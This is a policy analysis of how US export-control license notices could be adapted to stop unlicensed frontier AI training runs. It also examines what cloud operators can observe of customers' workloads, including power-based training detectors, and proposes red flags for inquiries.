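Part 744 of the EAR restricts exports according to who will use them and for what, and many of its sections follow the same pattern. In section 744.23, BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, one paragraph requires a license for certain items if the exporter has "knowledge" that they will go to, say, a supercomputer in China. A second paragraph lets BIS inform a company that it needs a license for a specific export to a certain user because there is "an unacceptable risk" of such a use. This second paragraph does not mention knowledge, so a company that BIS has notified needs a license whatever it believed before. For a civil penalty, BIS would only have to prove that the company received the notice and exported without a license.

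Under section 744.23, only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration can give an individual notice or direct someone else to give it. The notice may be oral, but a signed letter must follow within two working days. BIS can also inform all exporters at once by amending the EAR. This method dates to at least 2001, when BIS's predecessor, the Bureau of Export Administration, used nearly the same wording.

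A notice can interrupt a transaction that has already begun. BIS's *Conforming Changes to Certain End-User/End-Use Based Controls in the EAR* (2008) clarified that a company that receives a notice while a shipment is in transit cannot complete the shipment without a license. For a cloud operator, the equivalent would be a training run under way. However, the version of this clause in BIS's *Control Policy* (2024) does not include 744.23 in its list of sections to which the clause applies. A training law should apply the rule to every notice.

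Section 744.6 is the closest model for renting out computing power, which is a service. It restricts Americans from supporting weapons programs or military intelligence in certain countries, including by performing a service that they know may help. BIS can inform them that they need a license because an activity "could involve" such support, which is a low threshold. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2022) used this power to inform the public that certain work for Chinese chip factories required a license. But as it stood in 2024, the public notice applied only to people who knew that their work fit one of its descriptions. A notice settles what the recipient knows about a customer if it names that customer, but not if the recipient must still recognize the customer from a description.

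BIS also sends weaker letters, which its *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024) compares with "is informed" notices.

| Letter | What BIS tells the company | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier list | These foreign companies may be diverting goods | Look for red flags and resolve any before proceeding |
| Project Guardian request | Watch for this customer, or for inquiries about this product | Refuse or suspend the order and contact BIS |
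| Red-flag letter | Your customer may have illegally passed on goods like these before | Resolve the red flag, apply for a license or drop the sale |
| "Is informed" notice | These items or activities need a license; this is how to apply and how BIS will decide | Obtain a license before proceeding |

BIS treats a red-flag letter as notice of a high probability that a violation may occur, which nearly matches its definition of knowledge. The recipient can still go ahead if it finds good evidence that the customer has changed its conduct. An "is informed" notice, however, imposes a license requirement that the recipient cannot remove by investigating.

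### Nvidia and AMD in 2022

On August 26, 2022, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license, effective immediately, to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China and Russia. The requirement also covered future chips that matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of their links to other chips. According to the company filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* (2022), officials cited the risk of military use. Nvidia had no customers in Russia, but the requirement might affect about $400 million in sales it had forecast from China. AMD, a rival chipmaker, received a similar letter.

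The government softened the order within days. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US Govt Approval for H100 Circuit Exports* (2022) reported that Nvidia could continue the exports it needed to develop the H100, support American users of the A100 until March 2023, and ship orders through Hong Kong until September 2023.

The letters bound only the companies that received them. Intel and the startup Cerebras were pursuing the same market, as Reuters' *Biden to hit China with broader curbs on US chip and tool exports* (2022) reported. A Commerce Department official told Reuters that the department generally tries to turn such letters into regulations. It did so on October 7, six weeks after the notice to Nvidia, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS imposes significant new export controls on China regarding semiconductors and supercomputers* (2022). In a letter published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee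 (2022), Representative Michael McCaul asked why only some companies had received notices and why some appeared to have exemptions and grace periods.

### Chip-design software in 2025

In May 2025, BIS wrote to Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, the three main suppliers of chip-design software. Cadence disclosed that it needed a license whenever a party to a transaction was in China or was a Chinese military user anywhere. Chinese customers could keep using software they had installed, but the suppliers could not send them updates or patches. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) called this approach novel because such notices had traditionally named particular customers, not a whole country. The law firm linked the letters to trade negotiations over rare earth minerals and said BIS might retract them if relations improved.

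BIS did so in early July. Hemmelgarn (2025) announced in *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* that Siemens had restored full access for its Chinese customers. The risk of military use is unlikely to have become acceptable in six weeks, so the letters look more like a bargaining tool. If a licensing authority used notices this way, operators would doubt its claims about their customers.

### The letter to Anthropic in 2026

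The June 2026 action against the AI company Anthropic was an "is informed" notice. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies it as one based on the text Bloomberg published. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. It reports that the letter cited both section 744.22 of the EAR, which concerns military intelligence in China, Russia and several other countries, and a statutory power to set interim controls on emerging technologies.

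Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter on June 12. It required a license to export or transfer Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located," according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Reuters saw a copy and reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that officials feared foreign military intelligence services could use the models. Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched off both models for everyone.

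On June 26, Lutnick exempted a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls, but only for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later, the Commerce Department withdrew the controls entirely, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

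The letter's legal basis was weak. Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, but the letter covered all foreigners. Mayer Brown points out that the letter also departed from BIS's earlier position on remote access. It is only an analogy for a notice identifying which customer an operator must stop serving, because the letter restricted who could use a developer's finished models. It does show why a notice should name something the recipient can isolate, such as two accounts that an operator can cut off without affecting the others.

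### The case for notices, and the objections

A much smaller fine can deter an operator once it has received a notice. In the earlier calculation, the fine had to exceed about $282 million because the authorities had only an even chance of discovering the run and proving fault. After a notice, they already know about the run and can easily prove that the operator does too. If the notice arrives on day 30, the remaining 68 days are worth about $98 million in revenue, so a near-certain fine above that amount would make it cheaper to stop than to continue.

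Notices also give companies information they could not obtain themselves. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Suggests Exporters Use New Screening Database to Minimize Russia Risks* (2024) reports that Matthew Axelrod, then BIS's top enforcement official, defended the agency's letters and lists as a way to help exporters screen customers. But BIS would not explain why it had sent the names of nearly 700 foreign suppliers to selected companies without publishing them. Suppliers who don't know they were named cannot correct a mistake, and exporters that did not receive the letter may keep selling to them.

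Publication would deal with both problems, but it would also alert the developer, who could then copy its model and leave. For a training notice, the authority could keep the names secret until the operator has stopped the run and secured the model, then publish them with as much of its reasoning as it can safely disclose. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) asked the Commerce Department for public guidance of this kind, covering the threat, the steps that would resolve it and whether other companies' models might face the same restrictions.

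Private letters can also distort competition, even when officials mean to treat companies alike. Cadence's letter was dated May 23, 2025, while Synopsys received its own on May 29, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* (2025). Six days matter little in a market for annual software licenses, but the same gap between cloud operators would matter more if a developer cut off by one could move its half-trained model to another. Sending the notice to every operator with a large enough cluster would solve this, and few operators have one.

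Ensuring that anyone checks the government's reasoning is harder. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July 2026 that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reported. Representative Gregory Meeks complained at the same hearing that private letters were replacing rules that apply equally to everyone. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over the order but dropped the case after the government lifted the order, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court therefore ruled on whether the order was lawful. An agency can avoid a ruling this way if it withdraws its notices quickly enough.

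An expiry date would at least force officials to re-examine the evidence. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reported that Lutnick kept the remaining restrictions on Anthropic in effect "until further notice." By contrast, two of Nvidia's permissions in 2022 had end dates.

Operators may also treat the lack of a notice as approval, assuming the government would have written if it were worried. Section 744.23 guards against this by providing that the absence of a notice does not excuse a company from the ordinary license requirements. The notice paragraph of section 744.22, BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, has no such sentence. A training law should include one, because the authority will miss many runs and needs operators to act on their own suspicions.

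### A notice for training licenses

The terms below are a proposal, which borrows from Part 744 but adds an appeal and an expiry date.

| Element | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Issuer | A named senior official of the licensing authority; a second agency must agree within three days |
| Target | Accounts by number and legal name, or a particular cluster if the authority does not know the customer |
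| Evidence | Reasonable grounds for suspicion for a seven-day pause; more likely than not for a longer stop |
| Required action | Block transfers of the model, preserve a copy, then halt the computation |
| Deadline | One hour to block transfers, 24 hours to halt the computation |
| Appeal | The operator or the customer may go to a judge with access to secret evidence, who decides within seven days |
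| Related accounts | Within 72 hours, compare owners, payers, signatories and network links, and report any matches |
| Expiry | 30 days, unless the official renews the notice with current reasons |

The evidence threshold has two levels because a short pause does much less damage than a long one. Developers routinely save copies of a partly trained model, so a pause delays them but loses little completed work. At $2 per chip-hour, a seven-day pause on both accounts in the running example costs about $10 million. If the suspicion proves wrong, the government should pay that cost, which would also discourage careless notices. BIS's phrase "unacceptable risk" is too vague for this purpose because it doesn't specify how likely the forbidden use must be.

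The operator should block transfers before it halts the chips, because the customer will notice the halt and may download the model if the connection is still open. The operator should tell the customer that it is acting under an official order only after it has blocked transfers. The law would also have to protect the operator from breach-of-contract claims.

The operator should have to check for related accounts only in records it already holds. If those records link another account to the one covered by the notice, the operator would have to report the match and treat it as a red flag, even though it would not prove that both accounts belong to the same project. Without this duty, a developer could keep training after a notice because officials had found only one of its companies.

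### Notices under an international regime

An international agency might be the first to spot a training run split between countries, because no single government would see all of it. But its notices would bind an operator only if the operator's own country gave them legal force. United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, which BIS cited in its 2008 rule, similarly requires states to control exports of materials for weapons of mass destruction and to punish violations. It leaves those states to regulate their own companies.

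A training treaty could follow this model. The agency would send its finding to the country where the data center is, and that country would have to issue a national notice within 24 hours. Alternatively, each country could pass a law making the agency's notices directly binding on operators. This would be faster, but many legislatures would dislike letting an international official shut down a domestic company's customer.

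Even without such a law, a letter from the agency would have some effect, much like BIS's red-flag letters. An operator that received credible evidence from international inspectors and carried on would struggle to deny being aware of a high probability of unlicensed training.

The host country might also refuse to act, particularly if the developer were working for its own government. Other countries could then stop supplying chips to the data center. The United States has some additional leverage because, as BIS explained in 2008, the EAR apply to American-controlled items wherever they go. That is not a power to halt any training run on an American chip, and a treaty should not rely on it.

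### The running example before and after notice

Suppose on day 30 the licensing authority learns from an informant that the two companies are fronts for one developer. By then the companies have performed about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Both pay from the same bank account, but nobody at the operator has noticed. Under the high-probability definition, the operator does not know the accounts are connected.

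The developer has also not yet passed the licensing threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If notices could cover only completed violations, the authority could not send one until day 98, so the law must let it act against a run it expects to cross the threshold. The authority sends a notice naming both accounts. The operator blocks transfers within the hour and stops the chips on day 31, when the run has reached about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

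The notice does not show what the operator knew during the first 30 days. If a manager had told staff in the first week not to compare the bank details, prosecutors could still use that instruction to show that the operator was already willfully blind.

An operator that ignores the notice is liable for doing so, even if low utilization leaves the run's final total at 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This is fair because an official told the operator exactly what to do and it could have appealed. A judge could still reduce the penalty because the run never needed a license.

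Suppose the informant knew about only one of the companies. The operator stops that account on day 31, while the other continues to day 98. Together they reach about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer could rent the missing 3.4 × 10^25 elsewhere. The search for related accounts should prevent this, because it would find the shared bank account within 72 hours. If the operator finds the match and doesn't report it, it breaches the notice, even though no official has mentioned the second company.

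## What an operator can see of a customer's training

The operator in the running example could find the shared bank account because every operator knows who pays its bills. It is less obvious that operators can tell what a customer's chips are doing, since they do not normally read the customer's code. Studies from 2026 suggest that electricity use and other outward signs often reveal training, although none tested a real run anywhere near 10^26 FLOP.

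### What ordinary business reveals

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan et al., 2024) uses operators' privacy policies and interviews with six operators to describe what they record. Operators collect most of this information to send bills, keep machines working and catch fraud. The table combines the paper's findings with two other sources of information, storage and support requests.

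| Information | Why the operator has it | What it can suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Contract, payer, addresses, log-in locations | Billing and fraud checks | Who the customer is, and whether two customers are connected |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Billing | The largest run the customer could have carried out |
| Network layout | The operator builds it | Which machines could work on one model |
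| Power draw | Maintenance | How busy the chips are, and sometimes with what |
| Traffic between machines | Maintenance | Which machines are in fact working together |
| Traffic in and out of the data center | Billing and security | Whether the machines are serving outside users |
| Storage volume | Billing | Whether somebody is saving very large files at intervals |
| Support requests | The customer wants help | Sometimes the purpose itself |
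| Readings from inside the chips | Maintenance, at some operators | What kind of work the chips are doing |

The operator would have to inspect the customer's files to see the training code, data, settings or model. Only these would show directly what the model is for, or that two accounts hold copies of the same model.

Customers can falsify some of this information more easily than the rest. A customer can give a false name or address but can hardly alter chip counts and hours, which come from the operator's own systems. A customer can also change a job's power use or network traffic, but this usually makes the job less efficient.

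Large customers also have to tell the operator a lot in advance. An order usually specifies how the chips should connect to one another, as Egan and Heim noted in their proposal for customer checks. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment Heim and Egan sent to BIS in 2023, reported that renting more than 512 AI chips at the time usually meant negotiating with the operator, which often designed the cluster for that customer. Support requests can reveal even more. If an engineer writes that a job on 15,000 chips keeps crashing, the operator learns that those chips are all running one job.

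Billing records are less informative about a run's size, because they do not show how much of the chips' capacity the customer used. One of the example's accounts would perform about 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP if its chips ran at peak speed throughout, instead of 5.0 × 10^25. Heim and colleagues suggest narrowing the range with counters inside the chips that record operations, or with estimates based on power draw and data traffic. Even a perfect count would be an upper limit for any one model, because the customer may have used some of the computation for failed experiments or for several smaller models.

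Traffic is the best evidence of a link between the two accounts. If their clusters are training one model, they have to exchange results over the operator's network. The operator can see where the data goes and how much there is without reading it. Two unrelated startups would seldom have a reason to send each other terabytes a day.

### Managed services and bare machines

In a managed service, the operator runs the software that starts a customer's jobs, watches for failures and restarts them. It can see, for example, that one job is using 15,000 chips and has been running since March. If the customer rents virtual machines instead, the customer chooses the programs, but they still run on top of a layer of the operator's software called a hypervisor, which the operator can use to take readings. Heim and Egan note in their comment to BIS that Amazon and other operators already use hypervisors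 to detect cryptocurrency mining, which their terms of service restrict.

A customer that rents "bare-metal" machines controls all the software on them, so the operator has difficulty collecting readings from inside the chips. If the operator asks the customer to send those readings, it has to trust software that the customer could have altered. But the operator still runs the network, as Heim and colleagues note, and it also supplies the electricity, so it can measure traffic and power with its own equipment.

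A managed service could easily follow a rule that required operators to review job logs, but a company that rents out bare machines could not. Under a reason-to-know rule, an operator could also limit what it knows by offering only bare machines. Chip-hours, network layout, traffic and power are a better basis for a common standard because both kinds of operator can measure them.

### Why pretraining is recognizable

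Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns general patterns from a very large body of text or other data. It leaves a recognizable trace because thousands of chips repeat the same cycle together:

1. Each group of chips takes its share of the data and runs it through the model. This is the forward pass.
2. The chips then work backward through the model to calculate how each parameter should change. This backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and the chips draw a lot of power during both.
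3. The chips exchange their results so that every copy of the model receives the same update. They have to wait for the slowest chip, and their power draw falls.
4. The chips apply the update. Memory speed limits this step more than arithmetic does, so it too tends to draw less power. Then the cycle starts again.

The cycle of computing and synchronizing repeats about once a second, according to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). The paper uses a model of power draw that other researchers built from published measurements. In that model, computing takes up 55% to 80% of each cycle, and power falls by about 30% while the chips synchronize. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the drop for 15,000 of them would be about 3 megawatts. Data center and grid operators already treat such swings as an engineering problem.

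But the rhythm depends on the model. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of one. At 40% utilization, one account in the example performs about 5.9 × 10^18 operations a second. If its model has 100 billion parameters and processes 10 million tokens in each cycle, a cycle needs 6 × 10^18 operations and lasts about a second. With a trillion parameters, a cycle would last about ten seconds. An operator would therefore have to search for the rhythm across a wide range of cycle lengths.

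Pretraining can also continue for weeks at nearly constant load, interrupted only when something breaks. A chatbot's servers are usually quieter at night and constantly send short replies to many outside addresses, whereas most pretraining traffic stays inside the cluster. Heim and Egan proposed these differences as indicators in their comment to BIS, but they called the work early research and did not test the indicators.

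Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model, called checkpoints. The operator can also see the bursts of writing this causes in its storage system, without opening the files. Each checkpoint includes the parameters and the running averages that the training method uses. With a common method, these take up about 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model.

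### Work that looks like training

Inference, which means running a finished model, is easiest to recognize when people are using the model live. It is harder when a company runs millions of stored documents through a model overnight, because the load is steady, there are no outside users, and the chips may work in regular cycles. Kimpson and colleagues' detector looks for a repeating schedule, which can have causes other than training. They warn that such overnight jobs could set it off, as could groups of servers that only process incoming prompts.

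Scientific simulation can look even more like pretraining. A weather model divides the atmosphere among many chips, which calculate a short time step, exchange results with their neighbors and repeat. It also saves its progress in case a machine fails. Chip counters can help distinguish the two, because AI work generally uses lower-precision numbers than scientific work, but operators have trouble reading those counters on bare-metal machines. If the customer is a weather service, the operator may be able to tell faster from the contract.

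Reinforcement learning combines training and inference. The model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, and it can take up most of the computation. Developers may use separate chips for generating attempts and updating parameters. An operator watching only the chips that generate attempts would see activity very similar to that of an ordinary chatbot service, even though it is part of a training run.

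None of the three 2026 studies below lists reinforcement learning among its training workloads, so their error rates do not measure how often an operator would miss it. This gap is serious because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to improve their models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cautions more generally that regulation may no longer be able to rely on the distinction between training and inference as the two converge. A licensing law could partly avoid the problem by counting all computation on a large cluster as training, except for any part the customer shows was not.

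### How accurate the classifiers are

Heim and colleagues describe a 2022 classifier that distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy, using records of more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing center. They doubted that this was accurate enough for an operator, since a 5% error rate could mean reporting many innocent customers to a regulator. Earlier studies also relied mostly on jobs that the researchers ran themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and real customers' jobs are more varied.

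*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) is the study closest to an operator's situation. One of its scenarios is a customer who rents chips and disguises training as something else. Rahman and Tajdari took nine readings that Nvidia chips provide as standard, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine chip models. Their classifier, which decided only whether a chip was training a model, was right 98.2% of the time. It missed 1.1% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work.

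Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power drawn by a single Nvidia H200 from outside the chip, using a probe clamped around its supply cables and recording 10 million samples a second. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, even for language models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was the parameter update, which does not occur in inference.

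An operator is unlikely to clamp a probe onto each of 30,000 chips, so Kimpson and colleagues tested whether one meter for a whole facility would be enough. They simulated data centers whose main job was either training or inference, each with several smaller training jobs in the background. Their method follows the rhythm of training as it speeds up and slows down. It detected at least 96% of the training in five-minute recordings, with a threshold set to give false alarms in 1% of the recordings without a main training job. The meter needed only two readings a second.

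These figures come from simulated power use, and the simulation is weakest for inference. The researchers built that part themselves and have not checked it against measurements from real data centers. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, there will be more false alarms.

All three studies also tested cases in which customers or operators try to hide training. The last column of the table gives the results for the most difficult disguises.

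| Study | Data | Classes | Result without a special disguise | Errors | Largest job | Detection of the hardest disguises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs, chip readings once a second | Training, other | 98.2% accuracy (some disguised runs included) | 3.06% of other work flagged | 8 chips | 43–87% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 power recordings of five seconds | Training, inference, non-AI | 97% accuracy | 3% of recordings misclassified, in any direction | 1 chip | 48–88%; at least 98% with an added rule |
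| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a data center | Main job is training or inference | At least 96% of training detected | 1% of five-minute recordings, by design | Simulated only | 87% of runs within a day |

The figures in the last column are not directly comparable. Rahman and Tajdari tested their classifier on disguises that were not in its training data, and it caught all of them only after they were added. Gargiulo and Kulp reached 98% only after adding a rule for the disguise that had evaded detection. An operator would do worse against a disguise nobody had anticipated.

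Hiding training makes it slower and more expensive, though. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%. In a small experiment by Kimpson and colleagues, the most effective disguise required 93% more computation to reach the same result. At that rate, the developer in the running example would need about 189 days instead of 98 and would pay about $272 million instead of $141 million. The experiment used a model with only 30 million parameters, so the extra computation needed at full scale could be quite different.

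Large runs may be easier or harder to recognize than small ones. Rahman and Tajdari detected nearly all the disguised training that used several chips at once, because the chips had to communicate, and 15,000 chips have to communicate much more. But a real data center has many customers, failing machines and cooling equipment, which are absent from a test on eight chips.

Even a low error rate produces many wrong flags if most customers are not training models. Suppose an operator checks 1,000 customers, of whom 50 are training models. At the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari report, it would correctly flag 49 of the 50 and wrongly flag 29 of the other 950, so 37% of its flags would be wrong. Most of the 49 would be training models far too small to need a license. Checking only customers with thousands of linked chips would exclude nearly all of these small developers.

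Repeated checks cause a similar problem. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per period means about three false alarms a day at every facility. Kimpson and colleagues deal with this by adding up the evidence over many periods before raising an alarm. Their method gave three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a main training job. Operators have time to wait for such evidence, since a run that needs a license lasts for weeks.

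Classifiers will also need regular updates. Heim and colleagues point out that new chips and training methods change the patterns, so a classifier that works on this year's models may fail on next year's. A law that specified one pattern would soon be out of date.

### Runs that extend beyond one operator's records

A developer can spread a training run over several accounts, operators or periods of time, so an operator may correctly conclude that its customer is training a model and still badly underestimate the run's size.

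The problem is manageable within a single company, because the operator can compare all its own accounts and data centers. It is much harder between competitors. Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that a high threshold would help. If the threshold applied only to new models that needed ten times as much computation as existing ones, a developer would have to divide the work among more than ten operators to keep each share at the level of existing models, and few companies had enough chips. This argument weakens as operators install more chips. In the running example, two operators supplying 15,000 chips each would be enough.

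Operators could share their records, but that might reveal business secrets or break competition law. In their comment to BIS, Heim and Egan suggested that operators use private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. Operators could use it to find customers who are close to the threshold with one operator and also renting heavily from another. To connect the two front companies in the example, they would need to compare owners and bank accounts as well as customers' names.

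Rahman and Tajdari point out that such a comparison also depends on each operator recognizing training on its own machines. If one operator mistakes its half of the run for a chatbot workload, the total will be wrong.

### Limits on looking inside

An operator that wanted more certainty could try to read the customer's code, but its contracts and technology often prevent this. In *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) reviewed the terms of the three largest operators. Amazon promises not to access or use customers' content without their consent unless the law or a binding order requires it. Microsoft denies its staff access by default. Google's terms are looser and let it process customer data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services.

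All three also offer encryption, and customers of Amazon and Microsoft can keep the keys themselves. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and on the network, but a chip generally has to decrypt the data to work on it. Confidential computing also protects data while it is being processed, by keeping it in a part of the hardware that the operator cannot access. If a customer uses it properly, the operator can't read the training code even under a court order, though it can still count the chips and measure their electricity use.

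American constitutional law also distinguishes between records and content. The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, but in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) the Supreme Court held that it did not protect the phone numbers a person had dialed, because the caller had given them to the phone company, which recorded them for its own business. Lu expects courts to treat chip purchases and usage logs the same way. Encrypted training data has a better claim to protection, but courts have not decided the question.

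The Fourth Amendment does not usually apply to a private company that searches for its own reasons, but it may apply if a law forces the company to search, since the company is then acting for the government. Lu compares this with the reporting of child sexual abuse images. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court held that Google had not become a government agent by scanning for them, because the law required it to report what it found but did not require it to look. Lu considers the Commerce Department's draft rule for cloud operators safe from a Fourth Amendment challenge for the same reason, since it required reports only of training that an operator knew about. A duty to read customers' code would be easier to challenge.

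Federal appeals courts disagree about whether officials may open a file without a warrant if only a company's software has examined it. Officials would have an even weaker case for opening a customer's training data without a warrant if an automated classifier had flagged only the customer's power use, because power readings do not show what is in the files. It would be safer to use the flag as evidence when applying for a warrant.

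Lu also argues that forcing operators to write decryption software would violate the First Amendment, which protects people from having to say things against their will. This depends on treating the software as speech, and a court might well see it as equipment. The argument is stronger against rules that make operators judge whether a model is dangerous, which is a matter of opinion, than against rules that make them report facts, such as a start date and the use of 15,000 chips.

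### Checking without reading

Confidential computing could also help an operator learn more, because the protected hardware can issue a signed statement about what it has run, which the operator can verify without seeing anything else. A customer might use the statement to prove how much computation went into a model or that it ran a required safety test. Heim and colleagues considered the approach promising in 2024, but developers had not yet fully tested it in commercial use, and researchers had studied it less for training than for finished models.

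If this kind of proof becomes practical, it would help honest customers most. Each of two unrelated companies with similar orders could prove that its model had used only its own 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP. A front company could not truthfully prove this, but it could refuse to try, and the operator would then have to decide how to interpret the refusal.

Until then, operators have to rely on outward measurements, which can harm privacy. Rahman and Tajdari describe their once-a-second readings as privacy-preserving because they contain no code or data. However, Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research that used physical signals to recover the structure and parameters of AI models, and similar indirect signals to reconstruct users' text. An operator that recorded 10 million power samples a second might therefore learn things about a competitor's model that it has no right to know. A law that relies on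 power measurements should cap the sampling rate at what the check requires, which may be as low as two readings a second, and set a date for deleting the readings.

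## Choosing which usage patterns count as red flags

Operators can observe far more about their customers than they can follow up, so a licensing law has to specify the few observations that require them to make inquiries. The two front companies in the running example may go unnoticed if the list omits shared bank accounts. But if encryption is on the list, the operator has to question nearly every careful customer, and its staff will soon stop taking the inquiries seriously.

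### Five tests for a fair red flag

A drafter could put each candidate through five tests:

1. The operator can see it without reading the customer's code, data or model.
2. It is much more common in unlicensed training than among lawful customers of similar size.
3. The rule defines it before the event, precisely enough that two operators with the same records would reach the same answer.
4. An innocent customer can explain it without giving away trade secrets.
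5. It does not merely stand for the customer's nationality or small size.

The visibility test is the easiest to satisfy because operators already keep billing, power and traffic records. The pattern must also be more common among unlicensed customers than lawful ones, which is a stricter test than it looks. Every unlicensed run draws a lot of electricity, but so does every other large job, so high power use is almost no evidence that a license is missing.

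Many sensible ideas for red flags are defined too vaguely to use. Egan and Heim suggest watching for requests for "significantly more" computing power than developers typically use for the most advanced models. One compliance officer might take that to mean 20% more and another three times as much. The drafter would have to replace the phrase with a number.

A flag also has to be something a customer can answer. Suppose an operator points out that a customer said it was running a public chatbot, but almost no traffic has left its cluster for three weeks. The customer might explain that it has been summarizing a library of stored documents. If the operator says only that a classifier gave the workload a score of 0.93, an innocent customer has no way to respond.

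### Sorting the candidates

The table applies the tests to 13 patterns. A strong flag alone requires an inquiry, a weak one counts only with another flag, and an unfair one should not count. The capacity figures assume the hypothetical threshold of 10^26 FLOP and 40% utilization, which the rule would fix in advance so that operators could calculate a customer's capacity from the order form.

| Pattern | Possible innocent explanation | Rating | Reason |
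|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity for at least a quarter of the licensing threshold | The customer has a large lawful project | Weak | All large customers show it, so it mainly decides whom the other flags cover |
| Capacity for the whole threshold, with no license number and no declaration that none is needed | The paperwork is late | Strong | An honest customer can put it right in a day |
| Refusal to state a general purpose or name the owners | Fear that a competitor will find out | Strong | A general answer gives little away |
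| Stated use conflicts with the load | An overnight batch job | Strong | The customer can point to the job that caused it |
| Separate accounts share a payer or storage | One corporate group has two projects | Strong if their combined capacity exceeds the threshold | Unrelated companies rarely do this |
| Clusters rented by different customers constantly exchange large amounts of data | One customer supplies data to the other | Strong | It is what a split run would usually require |
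| Matching orders in the same week | The operator sells clusters in standard sizes | Weak | Coincidences are common |
| Orders repeatedly just below the threshold | The developer chose smaller models so as not to need a license | Weak | That choice is lawful |
| New company with unexplained funds | An investor wants to stay private | Weak | The money is informative, but the company's age is mostly a sign of size |
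| Reseller that will not name its user | Fear that the operator will poach the user | Strong above a quarter of the threshold | The reseller can name the user to an independent auditor instead |
| Request to disable standard logging | A company security policy | Strong for billing, power and traffic records; weak for readings from inside the chips | The first group contains no code or data; the second can reveal more |
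| Encryption or privacy tools alone | Ordinary security | Unfair | Careful customers of every kind use them |
| Foreign owners, few staff or little presence online | The customer is foreign or small | Unfair | It stands for nationality or size |

A quarter of the threshold corresponds to about 7,500 H100s running for 98 days. Each account in the running example has twice that. To keep every account below a quarter, a developer would need at least five accounts. Each extra account requires another registered company and another contract, and gives the operator another chance to notice a connection. Lowering the fraction to a tenth would raise the minimum to 11 accounts, but the operator would have to question many more lawful customers.

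Flagging a missing license number will seldom expose a determined liar, who can sign a false declaration. The flag is still useful because lawful customers will almost never trigger it once they know the rule, and because a false signature is good evidence later. *Governing Through the Cloud* goes further, suggesting that operators could withhold computing power above a threshold until the developer proves it has the necessary approvals. It also suggests that operators monitor heavy users who have said they are not training models, which would show whether their workloads conflict with their stated use.

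Requests to turn off logging can be reasonable. A developer that competes with its operator may not want the operator recording detailed readings from the chips it uses, and the power studies suggest that this concern is justified. But a customer has little legitimate reason to ask an operator to stop counting chip-hours, since the count also protects the customer from being overcharged.

Encryption is different because it adds almost nothing even in combination with other flags. If, to use invented figures, 99% of unlicensed customers and 95% of lawful ones encrypt their data, noticing encryption would raise a 0.100% chance that a customer is unlicensed to 0.104%. A rule that counted encryption as a red flag would mainly discourage customers from protecting their data.

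### How much a flag proves

Nobody can measure how unlicensed trainers behave under a law that does not exist, so the following figures are invented too. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 large customers is training without a required license. A certain flag appears for 90% of those customers and for 2% of the rest. To avoid fractions of customers, take 100,000 large customers, counted across many operators and years:

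unlicensed customers flagged: 100 × 0.90 = 90

lawful customers flagged: 99,900 × 0.02 = 1,998

chance that a flagged customer is unlicensed: 90 ÷ (90 + 1,998) ≈ 4.3%

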